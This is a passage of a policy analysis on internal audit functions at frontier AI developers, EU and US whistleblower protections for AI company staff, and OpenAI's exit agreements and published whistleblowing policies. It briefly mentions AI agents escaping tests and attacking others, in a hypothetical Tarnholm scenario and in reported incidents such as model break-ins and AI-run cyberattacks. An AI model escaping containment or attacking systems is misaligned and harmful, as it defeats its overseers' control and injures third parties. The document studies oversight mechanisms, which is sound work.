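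The standards use a different word, objectivity, for the impartiality of each auditor. They presume that auditors lack objectivity when they examine work they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. This rule would be awkward for an AI developer, because its own safety researchers are the obvious recruits for its audit team. For example, someone who designed Tarnholm's biology tests in the spring could not audit them in the autumn.

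### Scope

Gomez and colleagues divide the possible subjects of an audit into the model, the systems around it, and the company's governance.

| Subject | What auditors can establish | What they would miss | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Whether tests reveal its dangerous abilities and filters withstand attacks | Theft of the model; new ways of attacking it after the audit | High |
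| The surrounding systems | Whether access controls, monitoring and incident response work in live use | How often attacks on the model succeed | Medium |
| Governance | Whether the right people decide on releases with the right information | Whether the technical controls work | Low |

Covering all three gives the most lasting assurance but costs the most. Governance audits are cheap because they consist mostly of interviews and reading, but they can miss what engineers do. The American credit bureau Equifax had risk registers and incident policies in 2017, yet it left known software flaws unpatched, and attackers exploited them.

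A company with a small audit team should probably start with governance and systems. The Code asks for assurance about processes, and other staff already test the models. Systems also matter more as models improve, because a developer that can no longer argue that its model is too weak to do harm must rely on its safeguards. An audit of safeguards should find faults like the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters against weapons misuse.

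### Staffing

An in-house audit team learns how the company works, can check later whether managers fixed a problem, and stays within the company's security rules. But outsiders may doubt that the company can audit itself impartially, and the team may lack auditing or AI skills.

An outside provider can start quickly with an established method and usually looks more independent. But it knows less about the company, which must either share its secrets with the provider or leave them out of the audit. A provider that also sells consulting to the company has a reason not to upset it.

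Gomez and colleagues favour a shared model, in which an in-house head of audit sets the plan, reports to the board and brings in specialists for particular audits. This model requires a clear decision about who is responsible for each finding. It also fits well with the assurance condition in the Code's presumption.

The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit at first, then shared the work with outside auditors, and had moved most of it in-house by 2024. An AI start-up could follow the same path, but starting with outsiders is riskier for an AI company because its most valuable asset, the model weights, can be stolen by copying them onto a few hard drives.

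### Frequency

A company has to decide how often to revise its audit plan and audit each area. The Institute's standards require a fresh risk assessment at least once a year, and its guidance recommends a quarterly review. Gomez and colleagues consider an annual plan with regular updates the minimum for AI developers. Updates require few resources because they mainly take up the head of audit's time.

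Risks can change faster than an annual audit plan is updated. In August 2025 Anthropic described cyberattacks in which people closely directed its model. In November it disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI had done most of the work.

Companies in other industries typically audit high-risk areas every year and low-risk areas every two or three years. They rarely audit the same area every quarter, because each audit takes weeks and uses the time of the staff under review. Gomez and colleagues would reserve quarterly audits for the riskiest areas or after a serious incident.

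A company can fill the gaps between audits with rapid reviews or continuous auditing. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks and gives a more limited conclusion. In continuous auditing, software checks controls automatically, for example whether every use of an unreleased model leaves a log entry. Staff get fewer requests for documents, but the company has to build the software, protect the data it collects, and have someone audit the software.

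### Access to sensitive information

Gomez and colleagues sort the evidence by sensitivity. Organisation charts and board minutes are the safest to share, and withholding them makes it hard even to plan an audit. Manuals and system documents are more sensitive because they could help an attacker get around the controls. Interviews and incident records show whether staff follow the manuals. Technical material, such as logs, test results and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), is the most dangerous to share.

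Auditors who see only the manuals can judge whether a control is well designed, but not whether it works. Under the Institute's standards, auditors with too little evidence can offer only "limited assurance" rather than "reasonable assurance". A board should treat "limited assurance" as a warning, particularly if the executives under review decided what the auditors could see.

Companies can give auditors partial access. For example, they can let only technical auditors see the most sensitive files, for a fixed period and in a "clean room" from which nobody can copy data. Apollo Research worked under limits of this kind when it examined the internal reasoning of two OpenAI models. METR used only documentation to review OpenAI's method for checking whether another model could be turned to dangerous uses.

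### One year at Tarnholm

Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 110 days between major model releases. Suppose Tarnholm releases models at that rate. If its auditors examined each model from scratch, their findings about one model would be out of date when the next appeared. They would do better to audit the processes that all the releases share.

The 2025 paper's sample plan gives 100 days to tests for dangerous cyber abilities, 100 to safety filters and 80 to incident response. Tarnholm adds 60 days for its release decisions and keeps 60 in reserve. That makes 400 days, about a year's work for two auditors in addition to the head of audit.

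| Period | Subject | Days | Who sees the sensitive material | What the risk committee receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Tests for cyber abilities, with the February release as the example | 100 | One technical auditor and an outside specialist, in a clean room | A report in April, well before the June release |
| April to June | Filters that block dangerous requests | 100 | The same two people, who also see records of successful evasions | A report in July |
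| July to September | Incident response | 80 | Both auditors read incident logs and interview staff | A report in October |
| October to December | The year's three release decisions | 60 | The head of audit and one auditor read minutes and risk assessments | A report in early January, before the next release |
| All year | Reserve for rapid reviews | 60 | Depends on the incident | A short report within eight weeks |

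For each finding, the committee needs a rating, the likely consequence, the recommended fix, the managers' response, a deadline and the name of the person responsible, but not the dangerous test results themselves. In an example from the 2025 paper, a company deleted conversation records under its normal rules before anyone could investigate an incident. The auditors recommended keeping records of suspicious sessions for longer, perhaps 90 days. Tarnholm's committee would see the following quarter whether the head of security had made this change.

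The committee also has to know what the auditors left out. This plan omits the theft of model weights, one of the highest-rated risks in the paper's sample register. Tarnholm relies on an outside security audit for that. Schuett warns that directors can get a false picture when nobody coordinates the different sources of assurance, and the head of audit is usually the best person to coordinate them.

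Suppose that in May one of Tarnholm's agents escapes from a test and attacks another company. The head of audit uses the reserve for a rapid review and proposes to bring the incident response audit forward and finish the work on filters later. The chief executive may object, but the committee decides. If the April report found the cyber tests unreliable, the committee also decides whether the June release should wait, because auditors only advise on releases.

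Some developers now release models much more often. Anthropic releases models every few weeks, so its auditors would have even more reason to focus on processes.

### Objections

Few people understand both auditing and advanced AI, and Schuett concedes that nobody has yet developed a method for auditing advanced AI models. He suggests training auditors in AI and AI governance experts in auditing. The shortage is a serious problem for audits of models but matters less for audits of security, incident response and governance, where auditors can use methods they already apply to other computer systems. For example, a competent auditor with no AI background can find out whether anyone read a warning before a release.

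Audits also slow companies down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett expects that auditors would have found flaws and perhaps delayed the release by further weeks or months. He replies that rushing is expensive too, citing the 9% fall in Alphabet's shares after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That example is weak because Bard's errors were factual, and an audit of risk management might not have caught them. A better reply is that most of Tarnholm's audits run alongside its releases and mainly take up staff time, and that a finding that does stop a launch has probably justified the expense.

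Founders may also ignore the auditors or win them over. Schuett accepts that executives often find informal ways to influence internal audit, and recommends outside assurance as a complement. Neither internal audit nor outside assurance can give a board more power than it has. At Meta, auditors could tell the directors that a risk process had failed, and Mark Zuckerberg could still outvote everyone else. But written findings can help directors who do have power. OpenAI's board gave staff no specific example to justify dismissing Sam Altman in 2023, and a file of dated findings and managers' replies might have supplied one. Schuett doubts that anyone can tell what an audit function would have changed at OpenAI.

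The security objection to internal audit is that each additional person with access to a model's weights could leak them. Clean rooms and time limits reduce this risk but do not remove it. However, governance audits do not require access to weights, so the objection justifies restricting some audits but not going without an audit function.

### Outside reviews of compliance

A company might prefer to hire an outsider once a year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for such reviews, which Anthropic and G42 had already committed to commissioning. The paper distinguishes them from adequacy reviews, which examine whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to control the risk.

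A compliance reviewer can confirm that Tarnholm ran a cyber test its framework requires, even if the test was far too easy. Such a review, like the audits under the White House accord, therefore cannot by itself provide the assurance the Code calls for. An outside review of adequacy comes closer, but its reviewers see less of the daily work than a permanent internal team and may leave before managers have fixed anything. Outsiders are usually harder for the chief executive to influence, which is a good reason to use both them and an internal team.

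Illinois will require the largest AI developers to undergo annual independent compliance audits from 2028 under Senate Bill 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. The requirement applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with their affiliates, had annual revenue above $500 million. Auditors check whether a developer follows its published framework, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The public gets redacted summaries. National Law Review reports that the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency get the full reports, but Hunton's description suggests that they may get the redacted version instead.

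The law also sets rules on auditors' access, according to LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315*. Those rules could give outside auditors a stronger position than they have under a private contract. Accounts of New York's law differ. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that it requires one audit when a developer becomes large enough, but the law firm Akerman saw no clear way in the law to verify compliance.

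TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that Illinois would require private auditors to make "highly subjective" judgements. How subjective the judgements are depends largely on how companies write their frameworks. An auditor can easily check whether a company kept a promise to test every model before release, but has to use judgement when the company promises to act "as appropriate". The law may therefore encourage developers to write vaguer promises, which are harder to break. An internal auditor who reports on adequacy could tell the board that a promise has become too vague to be useful.

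### Which developers have an internal audit function

Schuett found no public sign of an internal audit function at any leading AI developer. Among the 2025 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, Microsoft's came closest to describing one.

OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and published its Frontier Governance Framework on the day the state's House passed the bill, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Anthropic also supported the bill. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provides for an internal audit of systemic risk. Anthropic has an internal team whose job is to show how its methods for controlling models could fail. The team's criticism is useful, but its remit is much narrower than an auditor's.

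The internal teams promised under the White House accord may not fill the gap, because they also oversee repairs. Under the Institute's standards, a team member who directed a repair could not audit it for 12 months afterward.

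## EU whistleblower law and AI company staff

Unlike an internal auditor, whose job includes reporting problems, an engineer who comes across a problem may lose their job for reporting it. The engineer's main protection in the EU is the Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019). Member states have to write directives into their own law, so in practice an engineer relies on a national version, such as the Irish, French or German one. Since 2 August 2026 the Directive has also applied to breaches of the AI Act.

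### How the Directive works

The Directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including employees, freelancers, shareholders, directors, trainees, and staff of contractors and suppliers. Former employees qualify, as do job applicants who learn of the breach during recruitment. An outside evaluator who finds a breach while testing a developer's model therefore has the same protection as the developer's own engineers. The Directive also protects colleagues and relatives who could face retaliation at work because of the report.

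A breach is either an unlawful act or omission, or one that defeats the purpose of the rules. It must concern an area of EU law that the Directive covers, such as product safety, public health, privacy or network security. Someone reporting a breach must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and falls within the Directive's scope, but does not need proof. An engineer who meets this standard keeps the protection even if the report turns out to be wrong. People who knowingly report false information face penalties. The Directive also covers information about breaches that are very likely to happen, so an engineer can report before a release. It does not affect national rules on classified information, which could matter at developers that work for armed forces.

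Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. The threshold applies to each legal entity, so a large American developer's Irish subsidiary may fall below it. The company must keep the whistleblower's identity confidential, confirm receipt within seven days, have an impartial person or department follow up, and give feedback within three months. It must also explain to staff how to report to national authorities and, where relevant, to EU bodies. The drafters of the Code dropped a planned duty to tell staff about the AI Office's mailbox, but companies that meet the threshold still have largely the same duty under this rule, because the AI Office is clearly a relevant EU body for providers of general-purpose models.

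Staff can report directly to a national authority without using the internal channel first. The authority must confirm receipt within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. People who report to an EU body such as the AI Office are protected under the same conditions.

Going to the press is riskier. The Directive protects people who do so after an authority has received their report and failed to take appropriate action in time. It also protects people who skip that step because they reasonably believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public, that reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation, or that the authority would probably not deal with the breach. An employee whose company is about to publish the weights of a model it has unlawfully failed to test would have a fair claim to go public at once, because nobody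 can take published weights back. An employee who thinks the company's tests are thin would normally have to wait three months for the authority to act, and a developer like Anthropic may release several more models in that time.

Member states must ban every form of retaliation, including threats and attempts. Article 19 lists dismissal, demotion, pay cuts, bad references, ostracism, blacklisting across an industry and psychiatric referrals. It also lists financial loss, which should cover cases where a developer cancels an employee's unvested shares. These can be worth far more than the employee's salary at a fast-growing AI company.

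The rule on proof may be the most valuable one. Employees usually struggle to show why they were dismissed, because the employer holds the evidence. Under Article 21, an employee only has to show that she made a report and then suffered harm. The court then presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had duly justified grounds. If an evaluator gets her first bad review six weeks after writing to the AI Office, the company has to justify the review, preferably with records that predate her report. An employer that did not know about the report has a strong defence, so anonymity makes retaliation less likely but can make it harder to prove.

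Under Article 24, no agreement, policy or condition of employment can waive or limit these rights, including a clause that sends disputes to private arbitration. A person who reports under the Directive does not violate a non-disclosure agreement if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the information was necessary to reveal the breach. An engineer could therefore hand over the test report that shows the breach, but would struggle to justify copying the model's weights. The Directive does not excuse an employee who committed a crime to get the information, for instance by breaking into a manager's account.

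### Article 87 of the AI Act

The Directive mostly covers EU laws listed in its annex. When legislators adopted the AI Act in 2024, they applied the Directive to it through Article 87 of the Act instead of adding the Act to that list. Under Article 87, which took effect on 2 August 2026, the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*).

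Before that date, staff had only partial legal protection. The Commission warned that they had none if their employer punished them for breaking a non-disclosure agreement to report a potential breach of the AI Act (Creatives Unite, *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*). The Directive could still protect them if the same facts also breached the rules on product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

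The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that helps insiders at AI companies, went further in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), arguing that the Directive already covered the AI Act because the Act was a product safety law. That is hard to reconcile with Article 2 of the Directive, which covers only the product safety laws listed in the annex.

An employee who wrote to the AI Office this July about the attack on Hugging Face or the break-ins by Anthropic's models reported before Article 87 took effect. A court might still protect that employee against a dismissal in September, but protection under Article 6 depends on what the person reasonably believed when reporting. Sending the report again after Article 87 took effect in August would have been prudent.

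### The AI Office's channel

The Commission opened the AI Office's whistleblower channel on 24 November 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025). Anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models can use it anonymously and in any official EU language. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox where whistleblowers can follow their report's progress and answer questions while staying anonymous.

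The AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days, and within fourteen it tells the whistleblower whether it has the authority to handle the case. According to Pingen, it gives feedback on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. Three designated staff members receive all reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI, which had some input into the channel's policies, concedes that it cannot verify these protections in practice.

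Even a technically anonymous report can reveal who wrote it. If only six people attended the meeting in which a manager cancelled a test, a detailed account of that meeting narrows the possible sources to those six. An employee can also lose anonymity by picking the wrong form, because the AI Office runs a separate complaints tool that requires a name and contact details.

The channel accepts some reports that the Directive does not cover. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI*, it also takes reports about the internal governance of AI companies, so an employee could report that a Signatory's chief risk officer secretly takes orders from the head of research. But the Code is voluntary, so the Directive would protect her only if she had reasonable grounds to think the arrangement also breached the AI Act.

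### What the chairs asked for

The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had wanted this channel to match the national ones. The table compares the two kinds of channel on the points in the chairs' July 2025 statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces.

| The chairs' request | National authorities under the Directive | The AI Office's channel |
|---|---|---|
| Response deadlines | Seven days to confirm receipt; three months for feedback, or six in justified cases | Nearly the same, but as the AI Office's own promise |
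| Option to go public | Open if the authority takes no appropriate action in time | Unclear |
| Clarity about trade secrets | A report that meets the Directive's conditions is lawful | The same since August 2026 |
| Anonymous communication | Each country decides | Yes |
| Awareness of the channel | Authorities must publish contact details and procedures | A public web page, plus the duty of larger companies to inform staff |

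The AI Office's whistleblowing channel exceeds the legal minimum on anonymity and comes close to it on deadlines. However, the Directive's deadlines bind national authorities, while the AI Office adopted its own voluntarily, so an employee who hears nothing after six months has weaker legal grounds for complaint.

The largest gap is in the protection for going public. Article 15 protects someone who goes to the press after reporting "in accordance with Chapters II and III", which describe companies' internal channels and national authorities. Article 6 gives people who report to EU bodies the same protection as people who report to national authorities, which suggests that someone who gets no response from the AI Office should also be protected if they go to the press. A court could decide either way.

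A cautious employee can avoid the problem by sending the same report to a national authority. That authority probably cannot investigate the provider, because the AI Act puts only the Commission in charge of general-purpose models. But if the authority does not respond, the employee can clearly go to the press. In a 2025 guide, the Future of Life Institute likewise expected national authorities to offer the strongest protection.

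### The Directive and the Code's indicator

The Code's indicator on retaliation, the last one in Measure 8.3, uses nearly the same test of reasonable belief as the Directive. But under the Code the person's information only has to concern a systemic risk, while under the Directive it has to concern a breach of law.

Suppose a researcher at Tarnholm concludes that a new model could automate much of AI research, and fears that people will lose control of its successors. Tarnholm has run state-of-the-art tests, added every known safeguard, documented the remaining risk and decided to release the model. The researcher believes that the company has followed the law but that the law requires too little, and reports this to the AI Office. The indicator covers this report. The Directive probably does not, because the researcher does not believe that anyone has broken a rule or defeated its purpose.

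Article 55 narrows this gap by requiring providers to mitigate systemic risks, so most employees who think a danger is serious and badly handled will also have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. Employees who have no lawyer and describe only the danger are more exposed. Providers also have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, and until then poor testing of such a model may be dangerous without being unlawful. According to the Future of Life Institute guide, it is also unclear whether the Directive would cover risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model.

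AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends that AI whistleblower laws specifically protect disclosures about catastrophic risks, including dangers to public safety, health and national security. Under such a rule, employees could report a danger without first identifying the article of law it breaches. Employers could fairly object that the rule would also protect reports from people who simply disagree with a reasonable decision. Requiring reasonable grounds would filter out some of those reports, but less reliably than requiring employees to point to a breach.

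The Directive covers many reports that the indicator does not. For example, a Tarnholm employee who tells the AI Office that the company has published a false summary of its training data would be reporting a breach of the AI Act that has little to do with systemic risk. The Directive also protects someone who reports only through the company's internal channel, which the indicator does not expressly do.

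Someone with rights under the Directive who suffers retaliation can go to court for compensation, and member states must penalise employers that retaliate or try to hinder a report. The indicator gives the victim no claim, but it lets the AI Office treat the retaliation as a sign of a poor risk culture, only if the company has signed the safety chapter. Staff at Meta, which has not signed, have to rely on the law alone.

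### Twenty-seven national laws

Member states had until 17 December 2021 to write the Directive into national law, and many were late. On 6 March 2025 the Court of Justice ordered Germany, Czechia, Hungary, Luxembourg and Estonia to pay lump sums for the delay. Germany had to pay by far the most, €34 million. By April 2026 all 27 countries had a law, but EU Whistleblowing Monitor considered none of them fully compliant in *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026), and noted that the Commission had not yet taken action over the laws' content. The 2025 judgments penalised only lateness, so they did not help employees in countries with weak laws.

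The Commission published a review of the national laws in July 2024. It found that every country had adopted the main provisions, but several needed to improve the range of breaches covered and the protection against retaliation. Whistleblowing International Network's *How Effective Is Whistleblower Protection in the EU?* (2026) found persistent gaps, including in remedies.

Some differences between countries would affect AI staff directly. Not every country's authorities accept anonymous reports, and several countries allow people to go public only as a last resort. Support also varies. According to a Future of Life Institute guide, a Belgian public institute can pay towards a whistleblower's legal costs and provide psychological support. Germany's Federal Office of Justice advises people before they report, but the guide mentions no comparable funding there.

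AI Act cases raise a further difficulty, because a national law that copies the Directive's annex to define breaches may not mention the AI Act, and a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private employer. The employee still has a reasonable argument. Article 87 is part of a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and courts must interpret national law in line with EU law as far as its wording allows. Many countries have avoided the problem by going beyond the Directive's minimum, and according to JD Supra, a large majority have extended the same protection to other areas of national law.

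The Directive is now under review. The Commission missed its 17 December 2025 deadline to report on how well the national laws work and whether the Directive should cover more areas. Its public questionnaire ran from 28 January to 22 April 2026 (Nowers and Terracol, 2026, *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection*). The evaluation was still in progress when the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, published its own study (EESC, 2026, is the technical annex). The committee wants governments to collect and publish data on what happens to reports, which would show whether employees who use these laws keep their jobs.

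### Dublin, London and San Francisco

Suppose Tarnholm has offices in all three cities. In October 2026 it cancels a biology test that its Framework promises, releases the model anyway, and tells the AI Office that the model passed. One evaluator in each office sends the AI Office the same account of this through the anonymous tool. In December Tarnholm identifies all three and dismisses them.

The Dublin evaluator has the strongest position. She had good reason to suspect a breach of Article 55, and reporting to an EU body gives her the same protection as reporting to an Irish authority. She keeps that protection even though she reported anonymously and Tarnholm later identified her. In court she has to show that she made the report, so she should have kept a copy and the AI Office's confirmation. Tarnholm must then prove that it had a good reason to dismiss her, and cannot rely on a non-disclosure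 agreement or an arbitration clause. If Irish law does not mention the AI Act, she could probably rely on its protection for people who report dangers to health and safety. Her choice of national authority is less certain, because the Future of Life Institute guide found that Ireland had not yet designated one for AI, although it did have a general commissioner who receives such reports.

The Directive does not normally help the London evaluator. EU law stopped applying in Britain at the end of 2020, almost a year before the deadline for implementing the Directive, so Britain never had to follow it. Britain's own whistleblower law covers dangers to health and safety and breaches of another country's law. But the AI Office is not on the British list of authorities, so a report to it has to meet stricter conditions, which are easier to satisfy if he first told Tarnholm. In a letter, the Whistleblowing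 International Network (2025) and other groups urged the British government to accept an amendment that would make larger employers take reasonable steps to investigate whistleblowers' disclosures.

His contract may change the result. According to the Future of Life Institute guide, someone who works outside the EU under an EU employment contract is covered. If Tarnholm's Irish subsidiary employs him under Irish law, he therefore has a case for the same protection as his colleague in Dublin. The Directive has no explicit rule on this, so his lawyer would have to argue from Irish law and the general rules on cross-border contracts.

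The San Francisco evaluator can use the channel but gets no EU protection against dismissal. Before December she relied on the AI Office's confidentiality, which no longer helps once Tarnholm knows her name. If the false test result also misled Tarnholm's shareholders, the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) may protect her, but AIWI warns that this requires a separate procedure. California's SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, as METR (2026) notes, but mainly those who report to American authorities or to people inside the company. A 2025 federal bill, described in Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*, would protect people who report a failure to respond to a serious AI danger to public safety, even without any other breach of law.

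The Code treats all three alike, because its indicator refers to "any person" who gives the authorities information acquired through work for the Signatory, wherever that person lives. The AI Office could ask Tarnholm to explain all three dismissals, and such a pattern would badly damage the company's claim to a healthy risk culture, but this would not get anyone's job back. An Irish court can make Tarnholm justify the Dublin dismissal with evidence, but unless an American agency or court takes up the San Francisco case, the AI Office may be the only authority that asks about it.

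## Raising concerns at AI companies in practice

Most staff of the leading AI developers work in the United States, where EU whistleblower law normally does not protect them. Their contracts, company policy and a few American laws determine what they can safely say about an employer. In May 2024, OpenAI's contracts turned out to be far more restrictive than outsiders had known.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

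In the week that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned, a Vox journalist obtained the agreement that OpenAI gave departing staff. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) reports that the agreement barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity.

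Vested equity is the stake in a company that an employee has already earned, usually by staying for a set time. At OpenAI it could be worth millions of dollars. Many companies ask departing employees to keep trade secrets, but OpenAI was threatening to reclaim pay that people had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, left without signing and said this had cost him what would probably have become a huge sum.

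OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. That may be true, but a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out. Sam Altman admitted a day later that the provision existed and apologised, saying he had not known about it. The following week, Gizmodo reported that leaked documents tying equity to silence carried the signatures of Altman and other senior executives. Either the chief executive knew about the threat or he had approved documents without knowing that they put his staff's equity at risk.

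On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their vested equity whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also dropped the non-disparagement language from its exit papers and released former staff from their promises not to criticise it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. People who could negotiate such a promise were presumably quite senior, so the exception may have kept some of the best-informed leavers quiet.

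### The "right to warn" letter and the SEC complaint

Less than two weeks later, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven had worked at OpenAI or still did, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. The signatories asked companies to make four commitments:

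- not to make or enforce agreements that ban criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay;
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- to support open criticism, including in public, as long as it protects trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

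The last of these goes furthest, but the signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists. They wanted more than ordinary whistleblower protection, which focuses on illegal activity, because many of the dangers they feared were not yet regulated. The Washington Post reported that summer that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of its GPT-4o model to meet its own launch date. An employee who reported this at the time would have struggled to name a law the company had broken.

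The exit agreements were easier to challenge, because US rules forbid companies from preventing people from reporting to the SEC, the securities regulator. In June 2024 anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers filed an SEC complaint that, according to The Decoder, accused the company of using agreements that penalised employees for raising concerns with regulators. A follow-up letter on 1 July urged the SEC to enforce its rules, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy respected employees' rights and that it had already changed its exit process.

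The whistleblowers' lawyer said the SEC had responded, but The Washington Post could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) then wrote to Altman, asking for the revised agreements and the number of employees who had sought OpenAI's permission to give information to federal authorities. That number matters because employees who have to ask permission reveal to their employer that they want to make a report.

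Former staff became more willing to speak. Fortune (2025) reported that 12 of them filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2025. One, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had lied to employees about his knowledge of company practices and his part in them. Markov's statement should be treated with some caution, because he had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and it supported one side of a bitter dispute. But a year earlier, anyone bound by the old agreement would have risked their shares by making such a statement.

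### Which companies publish a policy

OpenAI published its whistleblower policy in October 2024, before any other leading AI developer, and replaced it with a much longer version on 12 January 2026. Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a policy that covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and kept its rules on other misconduct private. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reported that four other major companies, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI, had published nothing or only fragments. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, had responded to AIWI's campaign for publication with a cease-and-desist letter.

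The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found no public whistleblowing policy at the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. In July 2026, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still urged all three to establish and publicise one.

The most detailed comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), which scores each developer from 0 to 10 on a long list of points. The scores are based on public documents and the companies' survey answers.

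| What the policy should provide | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous reporting, with a way to reply | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Information about reporting to outside authorities | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| A list of banned forms of retaliation | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Exceptions to secrecy and non-disparagement agreements | 10 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection for contractors, former staff and others | 10 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
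| Confirmation of receipt within seven days | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all points | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

Google came first even though outsiders could not read its full policy, so its score depends heavily on what the company said about itself. AIWI's *AI Companies*, an open call to publish these policies, cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in the Netherlands that put Google among the bottom three. The differences at the top of the table are too small to mean much, but the gap between the first three companies and the other two is large enough to take seriously. The scores also predate the two newest policies.

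No company got any credit for measuring whether its reporting system worked, or for checking, over the year after a case closed, whether the person who reported had suffered for it.

By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute considered the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) notes that the US labour board had found such clauses at Meta illegal. It also describes the case of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook. In 2025 an arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting her critical memoir. She had left long before the present AI race, but Meta's AI researchers can see what happened to her.

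### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies cover

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. Former employees and job applicants appear only in an appendix for the EU, where the Directive protects them. Staff can report anonymously through an externally hosted hotline that lets the company reply without learning who they are. They may also report to an outside authority at any time without telling OpenAI, and the company promises not to retaliate. Except in the EU appendix, the policy offers no protection for going to the press, and it lists media leaks as misconduct.

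OpenAI treats reports of misconduct differently from "AI Safety Concerns". A misconduct report leads to an investigation. OpenAI aims to confirm receipt within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. In some cases, including those involving retaliation, it may check on the person who reported it again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes. A safety concern leads only to a review, in which the compliance team and subject experts ask whether the right people made the decision with enough information. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation and sets no deadlines for it.

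Suppose an evaluator notices that a required test is missing from a release file. This is misconduct if a manager skipped the test on purpose, but probably a safety concern if somebody forgot it. The evaluator often cannot know which happened, yet whether anyone investigates depends on it.

The review also determines who hears about the problem. The compliance team can pass a safety concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee, but does not have to. An employee who disagrees with the outcome has no stated right to go directly to the committee. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, therefore depends on compliance staff for these reports, much as he depends on executives for test results.

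AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI developer's. It welcomes the compliance team's larger role, because lawyers had previously run much of the process. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that those lawyers had a conflict of interest, since they would also defend the company against a whistleblower. AIWI still finds it unclear how independent the compliance team is. It also warns that employees normally cannot enforce company promises in court, because most American employment contracts let the employer dismiss people without giving a reason.

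Anthropic's published policy is narrower but easier to check. Reports go through an outside hotline provider, and research partners seem able to use the hotline too. Anthropic promises to monitor compliance through internal and external reviews, which AIWI says no other leading developer had publicly promised. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also describes an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for safety suggestions.

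### California's SB 53 and the federal bill

California has turned some of these promises into law. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing covered employees for certain reports or using contracts that prevent such reports.

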